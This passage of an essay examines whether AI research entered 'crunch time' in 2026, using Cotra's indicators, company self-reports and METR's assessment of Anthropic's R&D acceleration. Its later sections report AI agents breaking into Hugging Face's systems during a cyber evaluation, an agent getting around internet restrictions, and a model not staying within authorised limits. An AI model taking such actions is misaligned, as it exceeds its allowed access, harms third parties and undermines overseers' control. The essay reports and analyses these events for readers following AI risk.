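She also wants to see the results of any controlled experiments that companies run on their own staff, and reports of serious incidents, such as a model lying about something important and covering up the records.

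Benchmarks are the easiest of these to collect, but Cotra thinks they are the least informative. Even a perfect score on every benchmark available in 2025 would not have convinced her that an AI could take over the world. AI systems soon score near 100% on each test, and researchers have to write a harder one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that tests meant to stay difficult for years now last only months.

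Cotra ran into this problem with her own forecasts. In January 2026, she predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have a time horizon of about 24 hours on METR's software tasks. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, so she concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast was much too low. METR's measurements also became less precise as AI came closer to the abilities that matter for crunch time. The 95% confidence interval for the Opus 4.6 result ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR had only 19 tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, 14 of which the model had solved at least once.

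Productivity doesn't saturate like this, and Cotra calls it a "very late but also very clear signal". It is late because the company is already moving faster by the time anyone can measure the effect. If progress doubles in speed and researchers need six months of data to be sure, the company will have made what used to be a year's progress by the time they know.

Staff estimates are available sooner but are less reliable. Cotra cites a METR experiment that randomly allowed or forbade software developers to use AI, and those who used it worked more slowly. She did not expect that result to last, and later models are far better, but it shows why people's impressions of their own productivity need checking.

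Cotra wants companies to publish this information rather than only give it to a government agency. An agency with a few dozen staff might not interpret it quickly enough, or might not persuade anyone if it did. Publishing the data would let independent experts examine it, and she thinks it would be very persuasive if a well-known sceptic such as Narayanan changed his mind after seeing it. Policymakers in Washington or Brussels can't justify decisions with serious downsides using rumours from technology workers in San Francisco.

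Companies have reasons to resist reporting their progress. Competitors may try to copy a company that reports rapid progress, and investors may lose interest in one that reports slow progress. Cotra suggests that a third party could combine the figures into an industry average, though with so few companies, people might still guess each company's figures.

### What the companies measured in 2026

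In 2026, AI companies began to publish some of what Cotra had asked for, although they mostly measured themselves. In September, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from less than 1% in February.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic sorted about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and separate Claude models rated how automated it was on a scale devised by Epoch AI. Claude "leads" 26% of the work, which means it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

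This index comes close to Cotra's measure of authority. Its main weakness is that Claude rated its own contribution. Like a single benchmark, it could also rise sharply while ability improved steadily, if many kinds of task crossed its threshold at about the same time.

Other figures from Anthropic show how much oversight had already passed to machines. IT之家 reports that automated systems flagged about 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work each week for further checks, and people reviewed only the 50 or so with the highest priority.

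In June, Anthropic announced that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of that code had become the bottleneck. The share that AI both wrote and reviewed, which is what Cotra's standard measures, must therefore have been well below 80%.

OpenAI announced on 6 September, in *Research acceleration*, that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

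Self-reported figures can also be too reassuring. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion about risk. The staff survey was small and its questions were too coarse. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

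Independent researchers who had only public figures disagreed about what those figures meant. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. In a July note, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) used this figure to calculate that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumed that each line of code was as useful as before, and some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

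### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, meeting it requires both a doubling in speed and a plausible link to AI. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, overall capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI automation is the cause, rather than extra computing power or some other input.

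Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic's August risk report denied its models had reached this line, and that the company invited METR to check. RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI developing its own successors without human help. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal test scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR's best estimate, published on 5 November, was that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

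This is the strongest evidence so far that a window may be opening, because an outside organisation measured something close to Cotra's clearest indicator. It is still uncertain in several ways:

- **Method.** Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models.
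- **Comparison.** METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026). The recent pace would then look faster than it should.
- **Tasks.** Like Epoch's index, Anthropic's version covers work that is easy to check.
- **Secrecy.** In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers.

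Staff gave much higher estimates. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If they were right, some other constraint must have limited the overall speedup in progress to about twofold at most. But they may have overestimated the benefit.

Outsiders could hardly have detected this acceleration on their own. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the pace had not otherwise changed. The steeper trend became clear only with the unreleased models. The first of three recent ones finished training in July, roughly four months before the public learned about it. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR took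 almost three months to investigate and publish, which would be nearly a quarter of a twelve-month crunch time.

Experts also reacted differently to the same result. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Zvi had expected something like it, so he changed his mind only slightly.

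Shortly before METR published, Anthropic stated in documents for its planned stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thinks the company has already crossed it. Within about three months, informed people's assessments had gone from "not yet" to "perhaps very soon" to "already". They can't say exactly when progress became twice as fast, because the uncertainty range is roughly 1.3 to 3. Whether overall progress has become twice as fast is also open to dispute, because METR focused on easily checked tasks.

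Crossing that line would not prove that crunch time had begun. A doubling of speed would be expected at the start of a self-sustaining acceleration, but it could also happen during a growth spurt that later stalls. If a doubling is certain in the first case and has a 40% chance otherwise, observing one would raise a prior probability of 20% that the acceleration will sustain itself to about 38%.

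METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* also reports METR's view that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. Researchers were still using AI mainly as an assistant, and the crucial handover of AI research to AI had not happened.

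Forecasters still disagreed widely. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May, and their median date for AGI, if it arrives this century, was 2050. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) uses a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Cotra wrote in November that, on a naive extrapolation, superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. METR's findings might have changed some of the panel's answers, but probably would not have closed a gap of more than twenty years.

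### From warning to action

AI companies had begun calling for ways to slow down well before METR published its findings. In June, Anthropic called for a global mechanism, with checks on compliance, that could slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development. According to The Decoder, the company had three futures in mind: progress stalls; AI makes small companies enormously productive but people still direct it; or AI improves itself without human direction. Anthropic thought it was on the second path and considered a stall unlikely.

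In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress within the industry, and seeking international cooperation. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

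The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. That is more agreement among several leading developers than one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument. But Nvidia supplies many of the chips AI companies depend on, and the US government could greatly help or hinder coordination. Even people who agree that AI is advancing dangerously fast may disagree about what to do, especially if they expect rivals to continue.

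Companies paused some work in 2026, mostly after specific failures of control. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI later paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

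In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause on training and other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) links the pause to an agent that had got around its internet restrictions. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

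These pauses suggest that a company can act within weeks when something visibly goes wrong with its own systems. They are weaker evidence that anyone recognised a crunch time, because an escaped agent would be a good reason to pause in any period. A similar incident also might not happen in time to reveal an acceleration in research. An AI that helped its developers work twice as fast and never broke any rules might cause no alarm.

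So far, 2026 fits Grace's account better than the view that people either get a clear alarm or fail to act. Incidents, measurements and people willing to speak publicly all increased concern. But Yudkowsky was right that the evidence would remain open to dispute, and it is unclear whether concern can spread fast enough if AI research keeps accelerating.

### Earlier declarations of crunch time

People have announced or suspected the start of crunch time before. In 2023, Hadshar remarked, without naming anyone or giving dates, that people who expected transformative AI very soon presumably believed crunch time was already happening or had passed. Anyone who expected in 2023 that superintelligence would arrive within a year was wrong. But someone who used "crunch time" to mean only that the most important decisions were being made could still be right, since choices made that year may have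 shaped much of what followed.

The 2025 update of Davidson's model suggested that, under a range of assumptions, people might be entering crunch time. It forecast that most of society would wake up to AGI in 2026. This has held up fairly well among AI companies and governments, whose leaders now discuss the danger openly, but it is less clear that most of society has woken up. The update recommended preparing for opportunities, for example by drafting legislation in advance. It did not recommend desperate measures, because it forecast that crunch time would last long enough for good policies.

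In spring 2026, the podcast host Nathan Labenz went further, writing in The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* that crunch time was "arguably here now". He pointed to how quickly AI had overtaken Cotra's January forecasts and to reports that Anthropic's Mythos had found previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. He urged people to start acting if they had been waiting for AI to become serious.

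METR's later findings support Labenz's impression that AI research was speeding up, but they don't show that crunch time had begun by Cotra's definition, which requires AI to automate that research. In March, she gave a 10% chance that this would happen by the end of 2026. Her test was whether a company could dismiss all its human researchers and engineers and lose only a quarter of its speed. By early December, there was no public evidence that any company could do so.

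If crunch time lasts a year or less, events by spring 2027 should show whether Labenz was right that it had started. If it lasts several years, people may still be arguing about when it started long after that.
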